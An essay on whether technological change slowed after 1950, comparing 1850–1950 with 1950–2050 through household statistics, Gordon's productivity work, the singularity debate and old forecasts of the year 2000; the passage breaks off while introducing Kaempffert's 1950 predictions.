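# Gradual and sudden technological change, and how strange each era's future looks from its past

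## The claim about 1850, 1950 and 2050, and what would make it true

Technological change is the replacement of the tools, machines and methods people use. Historians and economists have long argued about its pace. Some think it is steady, some think it accelerates, and others think long periods of little change are interrupted by sudden shifts. The argument matters beyond history because most forecasts of the coming decades depend on some view of how change happened in the past.

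People often claim that 2050 will look no more incomprehensible from 1950 than 1950 looked from 1850, usually in reply to forecasts that this century will bring a break with the past. The wording has no known author. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* collects such forecasts from the heads of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including the prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that the 2030s will be "wildly different from any time that has come before". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil as expecting 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century. Doubters answer that people have coped with enormous change before. An article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2025) likewise argues that economics and history should make readers wary of extreme predictions about technology.

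Several writers have made similar claims. In *You Call this Progress?* (2015), the physicist Tom Murphy imagined one person who sleeps from 1885 to 1950 and another who sleeps from 1950 to 2015. The first wakes to cars, aeroplanes, radio, television and atomic bombs. The second finds a telephone without a cord that also sends something like telegrams, and computers that resemble interactive televisions. Murphy thinks it obvious that the first sleeper would be more bewildered. The essayist Freddie deBoer ran the same test with 1910, 1960 and 2010 in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* (2024). In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026), he moved the dates to 1926, 1976 and 2026, and judged that the earlier traveller would find the world "nearly unrecognizable" and the later one would find it "quite familiar". Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* quotes Alfred Nordmann, born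 in 1956, as saying that he has seen less technological progress than his parents did, let alone his grandparents.

The claim is only that the later century is no stranger than the earlier one. These writers go further and say that change has slowed, and deBoer counts the slowdown as evidence against an upheaval from AI.

### Four questions in one sentence

Whether the claim is true depends on which of at least four things it means. It could be about how much changed between the two dates, whether change accelerated, whether it came smoothly or in jumps, or how much of the later world an informed person at the earlier date could have described. A century can score high on any one of these and low on the others.

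The answers can be far apart, as two imaginary countries show. In the first, income per person starts at 100 in 1850 and grows 2% a year for two centuries. This is exponential growth, which means that equal periods multiply income by equal factors, in this case 1.02 to the power of 100, or about 7.2, per century. Income reaches about 724 in 1950 and about 5,250 in 2050. The second country grows 3% a year until 1950 and 2% a year afterwards.

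| | 1850–1950 | 1950–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 2%: income multiplied by | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Steady 2%: income added | 624 | 4,524 |
| 3%, then 2%: income multiplied by | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| 3%, then 2%: income added | 1,822 | 12,001 |

In the steady country, income grows by the same ratio in both centuries, but the later century adds about seven times as much income. In the slowing country, the growth rate falls by a third, yet the later century still adds more than six times as much. Change in the slowing country has therefore increased greatly when measured by absolute gains and decreased when measured by ratios, and both readings of the figures are correct.

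In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), deBoer argued that a 100-year lifetime is a tiny part of some 300,000 years of human existence, so nobody should expect theirs to be special. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) that a lifetime's share of history depends on how history is measured. World output rose from about $40 trillion to about $120 trillion a year within deBoer's life. In absolute terms, that rise is about 66% of all economic growth in history, but it is about 20% on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. By calendar time, which deBoer used, the share is 0.03%.

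deBoer and Alexander disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to predict a new one. How often something happened in that set is its base rate. Counting by calendar years makes sense for asteroid strikes, which are as likely in one century as in another. Inventions are not spread so evenly, so Alexander preferred to count by economic and technical growth. He put the chance that the greatest advance so far falls within a given lifetime at about 15%, and doubled it to about 30% for an upheaval on the scale of farming or industry, because history contains two of those. The estimate is rough because it rests on two events and some numbers that Alexander admits he eyeballed. deBoer objected that by this logic people in the 1810s had as much reason as anyone today to think their times extraordinary. They would have been right, because they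 were living through the Industrial Revolution.

The current debate about AI involves the same disagreement. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, and expect its effects to follow the same pattern. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this isn't enough to group AI with those technologies.

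A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend, measured by how many years of progress at the old rate happen at once. The steady country has no discontinuity in two hundred years, although its people end up more than fifty times richer. Suppose instead that one invention puts the country ten years ahead of its trend overnight, and growth then returns to 2% a year. Income rises by 22% in a day, but at the end of the century it is still only 8.8 times its starting level, instead of 7.2 times. A jump in a narrow measure can matter even less, since a prototype may beat the old record for its kind by a century's worth of progress and never be used outside the laboratory.

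Whether people can foresee a change is also separate from whether it is gradual or sudden. Someone in 1850 who knew the growth rate could have calculated the income of 1950 almost exactly without any idea what people would spend it on. A sudden change can be expected, too. When a new bridge opens, the time to cross the river drops in a single day, on a date that newspapers announced months before.

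### Where "incomprehensible" comes from

The word "singularity" entered this debate largely through *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based the date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, he gave a specific range, which has not yet ended as of December 2026, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

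Vinge's argument depends on speed. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out on living animals over generations. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds better than ours to gain a similar advantage over us and use it to build still better minds in even less time. He called this event the Singularity, the point at which "our old models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers, whose work involves extrapolation, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

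Vinge traced the term to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in history. Vinge noted that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential; without it, the world would just get more gadgets than it could absorb. This limits what the stories about sleepers can prove. If daily life changed less after 1960 than before, that is a problem for anyone who infers a general acceleration from the historical record. It is much less of a problem for Vinge, since on his account the world could stay quite intelligible until superhuman intelligence arrived.

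The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued instead that the Singularity has already happened. By the end of 1918, he wrote, technology had grown too unpredictably for even geniuses to extrapolate, human life had been transformed in disorienting ways, and vast inhuman systems, such as markets and bureaucracies, were processing information. The post is half a joke, but if it is right, 1850 to 1950 sets a very high standard of strangeness, and 2050 could be very strange and still fit the claim.

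### The exchange of July 1998

Eugene Leitl wrote on an e-mail list that no human could sensibly speculate about what lay beyond the Singularity. In *Re: The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked him whether this meant that Hanson's own forecasts of 2098 would be no more accurate, on average, than those an ancestor might have made in 1898. Leitl replied, "Essentially, yes", in a message Hanson quoted the next day, and said that if the Singularity came before 2098, one could rule out only what the laws of physics forbid.

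Hanson replied that a forecast can be good without ruling anything out, as long as it gives a higher probability to what actually happens. He listed six things that both he and the ancestor could put odds on, including how many descendants the ancestor would have in 2098, how long they would live and what religion most of them would follow. A modern forecaster can improve on the ancestor's forecast just by being less sure. Suppose the ancestor gives a 1% chance that the typical descendant lives past 150, and Hanson gives 20%. If it happens, Hanson gave the right answer twenty times as much probability. If it doesn't, he loses only a little, because he gave the right answer 80% and the ancestor gave it 99%. Under the standard logarithmic rule for scoring forecasts, someone whose probabilities match the true odds will on average beat anyone whose probabilities differ, but nobody in 1998 can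 check whether 20% is a better number than 1%.

His opponents conceded some of the logic but didn't find it useful. Dan Clemmensen (1998) had already accepted, in the same thread, that people in 1998 knew more physics than people in 1898 and could see the approaching curve more clearly. Clemmensen answered the point about probabilities with "True, but not very helpful", because he saw no way to choose among the physically possible futures. Eugene Leitl (1998) doubted that the six quantities would even keep their meaning, and his only response to the item on religion was the word "religion" with a question mark.

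Two later messages from Hanson bear most directly on the claim about 2050. In the first, Hanson wrote that knowledge of the far future improves bit by bit, and that he could see no cliff beyond which people know nothing. Two days later, he pointed out that prediction always gets harder with distance. Anyone who believes in a Singularity must therefore also believe that there is a special date, and that forecasts reaching across it meet an extra difficulty. The comparison of 1850, 1950 and 2050 isolates this extra difficulty, because both intervals are a hundred years long and the ordinary difficulty of distance is the same in each. On the reading about foresight, the claim means that no such date falls between 1950 and 2050.

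### Whether a mind can outrun understanding

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) used the theory of computation to argue against the idea that future minds would be incomprehensible to humans. Past a certain threshold, all computers can simulate one another and differ only in speed. No computer is as far beyond a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a general computer) as a Turing machine is beyond a finite automaton, a simple device with a fixed memory. Aaronson used this to challenge enthusiasts' claim that future AIs would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. If minds are like computers in this way, humans could follow a superior mind "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

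Vinge anticipated part of this. He distinguished a human-like mind that merely runs fast from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, sped up, would ever add up to one human insight. Aaronson would reply that dogs are below the threshold and people are above it. That is plausible as a point of principle, but following one day's thought of a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than ours would take about 27 years. A historian in that position might fairly call the period incomprehensible, even if the theorem implies that people could eventually understand it.

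In the same post, Aaronson asked whether anyone before 1950 had written an account of the 21st century that does not seem mostly quaint today. He meant this as a reason to distrust Kurzweil's detailed predictions, though he did not survey old forecasts. If every early account was wrong, then fifty or a hundred years of ordinary progress are enough to make forecasts fail, so we also have no special reason to trust Kurzweil's doubters when they confidently predict an ordinary 2050.

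Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he left room for surprises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build it for knowledge that it was far away. In May 2026, Thompson reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be improving itself by 2028.

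### A comparison with an unfinished century

The stories about sleepers all end in a year their authors had already seen, but the claim extends to 2050. As of December 2026, about 76 of the 100 years from 1950 to 2050 have passed, so roughly a quarter of the evidence for that period does not exist yet. The forecasts about AI concern those remaining years. Citing the claim against those forecasts therefore partly assumes the answer, unless there is a separate reason to expect the last 24 years to resemble the previous 76.

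Growth between now and 2050 could still change the result. In the imaginary country that slowed from 3% to 2%, income grows about 4.5-fold from 1950 to 2026. To match the 19-fold rise of the previous century, income would have to grow 6.2% a year from 2026 to 2050. That is fast, but some people have bet on faster growth. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if gross world product in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Fourfold growth over those twenty years means about 7.2% a year. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes a shorter-term bet offered by deBoer, that the American economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by figures such as unemployment, output and wages.

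Both wagers measure the size of economic change but not its strangeness, which is probably why they can be settled. Karnofsky took the bet even though he believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in human history.

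## Homes, health and travel before and after 1950

American homes provide most of the evidence that life changed less after 1950 than before. *Ten reasons why today might be better than the "Good Old Days"*, a popular article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gives the share of homes with various conveniences at fifty-year intervals. The economist Robert Gordon has made the fullest case for a slowdown, and his papers, starting with *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), give figures for travel and health. The later infant mortality figures come from a reader's comment on Phil (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The 1950 figures for farming and life expectancy come from official statistics.

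| United States | Before 1950 | Around 1950 | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with a flush toilet | 10% (1900) | 76% (1950) | 99% (2000) |
| Homes with central heating | 8% (1900) | 50% (1950) | 94% (2000) |
| Homes with electricity | 3% (1900) | 94% (1950) | 99% (2000) |
| Homes with air conditioning | 0% (1900) | 0% (1950) | 75% (2000) |
| Workers in farming | 40% (1900) | about 12% (1950) | 2% (2000) |
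| Life expectancy at birth | 45 (1870) | 68 (1950) | 79 (about 2012) |
| Deaths in the first year, per 100 births | 22 (1890), 10 (1915) | 3 (1960) | 0.5 (2014) |
| Fast ordinary travel | 25 mph by train (1870) | 80 mph by train (1940) | 550 mph by jet (1958), slightly less now |
| Fastest message between cities | seconds, by telegraph (from 1844) | seconds, by telephone | seconds, by phone or e-mail |

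Electricity and plumbing fit well with the idea that change slowed after 1950. The share of homes with electricity rose by 91 percentage points between 1900 and 1950 and by 5 in the next fifty years. The share with flush toilets rose by 66 points and then by 23. Central heating, however, spread slightly more after 1950 than before (44 points against 42), and air conditioning spread entirely after 1950.

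Part of the slowdown after 1950 is arithmetic. The share of homes with any convenience follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then leveling off as it nears 100%. Once 94% of homes have electricity, the share can rise only six more points, however much people invent over the next fifty years. A list of things that most homes already had by 1950 will therefore always show a slowdown after 1950.

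Homes also changed unevenly between 1850 and 1950, with nearly all the impressive changes coming after 1900. No American home had a flush toilet in 1800, and only one in ten had one in 1900. In most of the country, someone who fell asleep in 1850 and woke in 1900 would have found a house that still had no flush toilet, electricity or central heating.

### Gordon's special century

Gordon calls the hundred years from 1870 to 1970 the special century. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that economic growth is not steady, that some inventions matter far more than others, and that an unusual cluster of important ones arrived in the late 19th century. He sorts them into five groups: electricity; the internal combustion engine; running water, indoor plumbing and central heating; chemicals, plastics and medicines; and the telephone, phonograph, photography,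 radio and film.

Many of the resulting changes could happen only once. A survey of 1886 found that the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Once a home had a tap, no later invention could remove that work again. The Boston Fed's article recounts that in 1945 government researchers watched a farm wife named Mrs Verett wash and iron a 38-pound load of laundry by hand. She needed eight and a half hours and walked more than a mile. With a washing machine and an electric iron, she needed less than two and a half hours. The machines had saved her about six hours, so even a perfect robot could save her less than two and a half more.

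Gordon asks his audiences to choose between two options. In the first, they keep running water, toilets and the electronics of 2002, but nothing invented since. In the second, they have everything invented up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but must carry their water in and their waste out. Gordon reports that people laugh because the first option is so obviously better. *Prophet of Pessimism* (Wellisz, 2017) describes a shorter version in which Gordon shows pictures of a smartphone and a toilet and asks which one people would rather give up.

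The longer version is lopsided because it compares all of modern plumbing with ten years of additions to electronics that people keep either way. It also measures how much people value an invention, not how strange they would find it. Facebook would have taken longer to explain to people in 1850 than flush toilets, which would not have baffled them. Visitors to London's Great Exhibition paid a penny to use one in 1851.

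The economist Larry Summers, quoted by Econlib, thought his grandmother "would have been at sea" back in her girlhood home, while he would miss relatively little back in his own childhood home. Krugman (2016) judged that people today would find a 1940 flat quite usable, whereas people in 1940 would have been horrified by the housing of 1870. In *Sleeping on the wrong side of history*, the Australian columnist Pascoe (2021) recalls an American article from around 2000 that imagined one person sleeping from 1900 to 1950 and another from 1950 to 2000. All these comparisons are convincing about kitchens and bathrooms, but they depend on what people happen to look at when they wake up.

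Gordon's productivity figures support his argument less clearly than his examples do. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. To isolate the effect of new technology, he subtracts the contributions of better education and more equipment per worker. The remainder, which economists call total factor productivity, grew almost three times as fast in the middle period as in either of the others. By this measure, productivity grew no faster in the first part of the special century than it has since 1970.

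In *The end of economic growth* (2016), an extract from his book, Gordon attributes the slow start to delay. Electric power took decades to raise factory output, and cars were rare at first. Americans had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 26.8 million in 1930. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't help in comparing 1850–1950 with 1950–2050, because thirty of the fifty fast years fall before 1950 and twenty after it. The jet airliner, the interstate highways and most of the spread of television fall in the earlier period under Gordon's dates, but in the later one under the dates in the claim.

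Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who writes on the history of energy and technology, argued in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005) that most of the technical foundations of the modern world appeared between 1867 and 1914. They include electricity generation, combustion engines, cheap steel and aluminium, radio, and a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. An early version of Gordon's argument, summarised in the NBER's *The New Economy in Historic Perspective*, had placed his five great inventions in a similar period, between 1860 and 1900.

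Even if Smil is right about the inventions, daily life may have changed most at a different time. The first factory to make ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process opened in Germany in 1913, but most of the resulting fertiliser has been used since 1950. Smil has estimated that about two-fifths of the world's people depend on it for their food.

### Fewer deaths in childhood, longer lives in old age

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who thinks he has seen less progress than his grandparents did, uses his grandmother as an example in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. He lists what arrived in her lifetime: electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, the atomic bomb, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. In 1924 she was one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. As proof that these things mattered, Nordmann cites an 80%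 fall in child mortality in industrialised countries during her lifetime.

In the United States, deaths in the first year of life fell from 22 per 100 births in 1890 to about 3 in 1960 and about 0.5 in 2014. (Gordon writes that the rate was below 1% after 1950, which is too low for the 1950s.) About nineteen more babies in every hundred survived their first year in 1960 than in 1890, but only two or three more did in 2014 than in 1960. Rich countries cannot repeat the earlier gain because so few of their infants now die.

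As a percentage, though, the fall from 3 to 0.5 is 83%, slightly more than the 80% Nordmann emphasized, and it took only 54 years. His figure also covers older children, so the two are only roughly comparable. Still, doctors and public health workers seem to have cut the remaining risk about as fast after 1960 as before. As with income in the two imaginary countries, the answer depends on whether one compares ratios or absolute amounts.

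Life expectancy figures are easy to misinterpret because deaths in infancy pull the average down so strongly. Gordon notes that life expectancy rose three times as fast in the first half of the 20th century as in the second. After readers of Phil's post complained about the use of life expectancy at birth, he checked the figures and found that it rose 16 years for newborns between 1910 and 1950 but only about 8 years for ten-year-olds, so much of the early gain came from fewer deaths in childhood. One reader also looked at people aged 80 and found no progress between 1910 and 1960, followed by large gains.

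### Travel, messages and computing

Gordon's favourite example of a change that could happen only once is the increase in the speed of travel. Horse-drawn omnibuses moved at 3 miles an hour in 1860, and trains between cities ran at about 25 miles an hour in 1870. The Boeing 707 carried passengers at 550 miles an hour in 1958. Airliners today fly a little slower to save fuel. The economist Kay adds that the 747 he took across the Atlantic was recognisably the same aircraft as the one he had first flown on forty years earlier, and that commercial aviation barely existed forty years before that first flight.

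Ordinary travel speed has clearly levelled off, although it did so eight years after the claim's dividing line. The highest speed anyone has reached, by contrast, rose about 35-fold between 1947, when the test pilot Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound at about 700 miles an hour, and 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at nearly 25,000. That rise did not make commuting faster. Cheaper seats mattered more to most people. According to the Boston Fed, long-distance travel for pleasure was mainly for the rich until jets brought fares down in the 1960s.

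The largest jump in the speed of messages came too early to count for either century. In January 1815, British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their governments signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the ocean. From 1844, the telegraph could carry a message between connected cities in seconds. By the American Civil War, newspapers printed the results of battles within hours. Undersea cables were still to come, but someone in 1850 already knew the principle of instant communication. Gordon told Wellisz that "we are now elaborating on instantaneous communication."

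Whether newer communication technology is "elaborating" on older inventions depends on what is measured. In 1900 fewer than one American home in ten had a telephone, and long-distance calls were expensive and unreliable. Someone with a cheap phone can now make a video call to a relative on another continent or look up almost any published fact. The speed of messages has hardly changed since 1850, but most of the growth in what an ordinary person can send, find and see came after 1950.

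Whether change looks greater before or after 1950 depends heavily on which items are compared, as light and computation show. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that in 1800 a worker needed more than five hours' pay to buy, in candles, the light that an old 100-watt bulb gives in about forty minutes. By 1992 the same light took less than a second's pay, and electric lamps had already brought most of that fall by 1950. For computing, Nordhaus estimated an improvement of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times over calculation by hand, nearly all of it since the Second World War.

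Readers made much the same complaint about Nordmann's article. One noticed that its illustrated timeline gave the light bulb a very large picture and the personal computer a very small one. Another agreed with Nordmann at first, but changed his mind after listing developments since about 1957, including pacemakers, brain scans, satellite navigation, credit cards and container shipping. But a long list proves little, since nobody has agreed on how to compare the importance of different inventions.

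Gordon argues that the rapid improvement in computing took place in a narrow part of life. In his extract, he puts all American spending on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology at about 7% of national output in 2014. Food, clothing, housing and transport, which matter more to most people, changed much less.

Joel Mokyr, a historian of technology at Gordon's university, thinks this overlooks what computers do for science. In a debate that Kay attended, Mokyr compared them to the telescope and the microscope, which led to discoveries that nobody could have anticipated at first. The CAT scanner, for instance, needs both an X-ray source and a computer. This is a good argument against forecasts of permanent slow growth. It is weaker evidence that daily life has already changed as much since 1950 as it did before, because many of the discoveries he has in mind lie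 in the future.

### Goods that the statistics miss

The slowdown could be partly a measurement error if official figures leave out much of what people gained from computers and the internet. Statisticians calculate real output by removing price rises from total spending. When a better phone costs the same as the old one and the price index doesn't account for the improvement, the improvement isn't counted as growth in output. Free online maps may even lower measured output, because people stop buying paper ones.

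In 1995 Gordon joined a commission, set up by a US Senate committee, which concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. He argues that the statistics missed even more improvement in living standards before 1970. According to *Productivity and progress* (Modica, 2017), the index did not include cars until 1935, by which time most families had already bought one and car prices had fallen a long way. National output figures also leave out the value of clean water in the home and of children's survival. Gordon reports that when the economic historian Nicholas Crafts added a value for falling mortality, growth in income per person tripled for both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950.

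Siegel (2015), in *Robert Gordon, the Special Century, and the Prospects for Economic Growth*, repeats an extreme example from Mokyr about earlier medicine. Anaesthesia cost a few dollars per operation, so it barely registered in output, but patients would have given almost everything they owned to avoid surgery without it. Economists call the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay consumer surplus. Web search and video calls also produce it, but counting it would favour the later period only if the surplus on recent inventions were larger, relative to income, than the surplus on anaesthesia, running water and antibiotics. That seems unlikely, though nobody has measured it over the whole period.

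Better statistics would probably shrink the slowdown in productivity growth without removing it. Gordon calculates that if American productivity had kept growing after 1972 at the rate it had since 1948, an hour of work in 2012 would have produced $83.20 worth of goods and services, in 2005 dollars, instead of $53.90. To fill that gap, uncounted benefits would have to equal 54% of official American output, or nearly eight times what Americans spent on electronics, communications and computing. The economist John Fernald also found, according to MIT Technology Review, that the growth from digital advances was too small to make up for the lack of progress elsewhere.

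### Whether ideas have become harder to find

One possible cause of the slowdown is that each new advance takes more research than the last. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the number of researchers, adjusted for their pay. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5% a year, halving about every 13 years.

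An economy-wide figure could be misleading if researchers had spread out over more products, so the paper also covers particular technologies, including computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law, the industry's rule of thumb, predicted. But by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The main objection is that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling that number meant adding another 2,300. Doubling a chip with a billion transistors means adding another billion. By that measure, 18 times as many researchers added more than 400,000 times as many transistors per doubling. Bloom and colleagues chose percentages because, in widely used theories of growth, a constant number of researchers can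 keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate. Their evidence against those theories is strong, but it is weaker evidence that researchers now discover less in any everyday sense. Even if research productivity falls, growth need not slow as long as the number of researchers rises fast enough.

In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) lists the falling productivity of researchers and diminishing returns in the search for new drugs among the features of the slowdown. Writing four years before ChatGPT appeared, he also describes the effect of robots and AI as evolutionary, and says they replace workers slowly and only in a minority of industries. He cites a calculation by the economic historian Gregory Clark that industries producing less than 5% of American output do more than 80% of corporate research. Even great success in those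 industries would leave most people's work unchanged, since waiters and cleaners do much the same jobs as they did centuries ago.

### The comparison outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and Gordon limits his argument to the United States because it was the richest large economy for most of the period. He accepts that western Europe and Japan largely caught up in the second half of the 20th century and that China and others are following. His former research assistant Andrew Sabene told Wellisz that he takes comfort in countries such as India, where running water is still spreading. Siegel pointed out in 2015 that billions of people had never flown or driven their own car.

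For the world as a whole, most of the transformation that Gordon describes took place after 1950. The United Nations estimates that a baby born in 1950 could expect to live about 46 years on average, and one born in the early 2020s about 73. Americans made almost the same gain, from 45 to 72, during Gordon's special century, so the world took about three-quarters as long. An Indian family that got electric light, a tap and a mobile phone within two generations went through two of Gordon's industrial revolutions almost at once, and the view that life changed less after 1950 does not fit its experience.

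Income figures support the same conclusion. The economist Angus Maddison estimated income per person for most countries, and the Maddison Project has continued to revise and extend his work. His own last tables run to 2008 and use 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. American income per person was $1,806 in 1850, $9,561 in 1950 and $31,178 in 2008. World income per person was about $670 in 1820 and $870 in 1870, which implies roughly $780 in 1850. It was about $2,110 in 1950 and $7,610 in 2008.

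| Income per person | Multiplied by, 1850–1950 | Multiplied by, 1950–2008 | Yearly growth from 2008 to 2050 that would make the centuries equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.2% |
| World | 2.7 | 3.6 | −0.7% |

The last column is the earlier century's multiple divided by the later one's so far, converted to an annual rate over the 42 years from 2008 to 2050. To match the earlier century, American income still has to grow by a factor of 5.3 ÷ 3.3, or about 1.6, which is about 1.2% a year. World income had already passed the earlier century's multiple by 2008, so it could shrink by 0.7% a year until 2050 and the two centuries' multiples would still be equal.

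Whether American income grows more from 1950 to 2050 than it did from 1850 to 1950 depends on the forecast. Gordon expects output per person to grow by 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040. If that rate held from 2008 to 2050, American income would reach about 4.6 times its 1950 level, a smaller increase than in the earlier century. At 2.11% a year, Gordon's figure for 1920 to 2014, it would reach about 7.8 times. Outside the United States, income grows more in the later century under any ordinary forecast. These multiples are approximate because records for 1850 are thin and new and free goods are hard to measure, but the gap for the world is wide enough that fairly large errors would not close it.

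In Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), the economist Max Roser drew the history of technology as a spiral that begins with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago. Each turn covers 200,000 years, and twelve turns pass before people control fire. Farming, writing and the wheel are thousands of years apart. From 1800 onwards Roser had to stretch the timeline to fit in all the new technologies. He writes that for most of history people grew old with the technologies they had known as children, whereas recent generations have commonly lived to use things that were unimaginable in their youth.

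Roser's spiral timeline is good evidence that the last two centuries are unlike anything before them, and he uses it to argue that people should expect to be surprised again. It cannot show whether more changed before or after 1950, because the spiral covers so much time that both periods are a sliver at its end. His best example spans both periods. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903 and astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later, with 47 of those years before 1950 and 19 after it.

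## How well earlier writers described the future

Old forecasts are one way to check Max Roser's remark that recent generations have lived to use things they could not have imagined when young. If an informed person in 1900 described the world of 2000 well enough for people in 2000 to recognise it, that world was comprehensible in 1900. Scott Aaronson doubted that any account written before 1950 would pass this test.

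Wrong predictions are harder to interpret than correct ones. Someone who expected strawberries as large as apples would still have understood small ones. Omissions matter more, because a writer who left out something important may not have known it was possible.

### Watkins on the next hundred years

In December 1900, the American magazine Ladies' Home Journal printed a page of forecasts for 2001 by the journalist John Elfreth Watkins. Watkins wrote that he had collected them from "the most learned and conservative minds in America", but he named none of these people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Will Be Wonderful in the Year 2000*, presenting fantastic advances as the cautious opinion of very clever people is one of the most popular formulas in writing about the future.

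| Subject | Watkins's forecast for 2001 | The world around 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population of the US and its possessions | 350 to 500 million | About 285 million, or nearly 390 million if Mexico and Nicaragua had joined, as he also expected |
| Length of life | 50 years | 77 years |
| News photographs | In colour, from China within an hour | The same, but faster |
| Distant events | People watch and hear them on screens | Live television |
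| Telephones | Wireless, worldwide, with no operator | The same |
| Trains | Expresses at 150 mph; New York to San Francisco in a day and a night | 150 mph on short stretches; about three days from coast to coast |
| Ships | New York to Liverpool in two days | About three and a half days for the fastest liner ever built |
| Aircraft | Useful in war, but unable to compete with trains and ships | Nearly all transatlantic passengers flew |
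| Electricity | From rivers, waves and tides | About half from coal and 7% from rivers |
| Shopping | Pneumatic tubes bring parcels to every home | Vans bring them |
| Alphabet | No C, X or Q | Unchanged |

Watkins did best on communications. He also correctly predicted air conditioning, ready-cooked meals, fresh fruit from the southern hemisphere in winter, and doctors who could watch a heart beating inside the chest. Most of these successes extended something that already worked. When he wrote, engineers were sending photographs by telegraph over short distances, and doctors had been using X-rays for five years. He did worst on living things, expecting people to exterminate mosquitoes and rats and grow peas the size of beets.

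In his 1900 predictions, John Elfreth Watkins left out computers, antibiotics and nuclear energy, although he did imagine shells that could destroy whole cities. *Ten 100-year predictions that came true* credits him with ten successes. But his page has 28 headings, most of them covering several forecasts, so most of his forecasts could still have been wrong.

### Wells on roads and cities

H. G. Wells, already famous for his science fiction, tried a more systematic method. In *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, he assumed that engineers would soon build a light, quiet engine suitable for ordinary roads, and then worked out what would follow (Wells, 1902).

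Haulage companies would run motor trucks. Private cars would cover 300 miles in a day, and their owners would enjoy stopping wherever they liked. Motor buses would compete with suburban trains, but slow horse traffic would delay the buses, so bus companies would fight for the right to build their own roads. These would be wide and probably asphalted, with opposing traffic kept apart and bridges wherever routes crossed. Railways would lose many passengers but keep heavy goods such as coal and timber, and most lines would still be in use a hundred years later.

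This is a good description of a motorway, written when there were only a few thousand cars in Britain. Wells imagined an Englishman reading in 1910 that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of such roads, but Italy opened the first long one in 1924 and Britain had none until 1958. Governments built most of them, not the bus companies he expected. He also thought that moving platforms could take over much of the traffic of city buses and trains. As an example, he imagined seven of them side by side in a London underground tunnel, each going four miles an hour faster than the one before, so that passengers could step across until they were travelling at 28 miles an hour. He thought this particular line was unlikely to be converted.

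Wells's later chapters are just as uneven. He expected better transport to let Londoners of the year 2000 live across much of southern England, which is roughly what happened. But he thought a successful aeroplane would come "very probably before 1950", and the Wright brothers flew one two years later. He also could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking, while Watkins, a much less careful writer, had already predicted submarines that could destroy a navy.

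### Kaempffert on the year 2000

In *Miracles You'll See In The Next Fifty Years*, Waldemar Kaempffert (1950), the science editor of *The New York Times*, described how an imaginary family, the Dobsons, would live in an imaginary suburb in 2000. He said he would stay close to reality by considering only inventions that laboratories were already working on.

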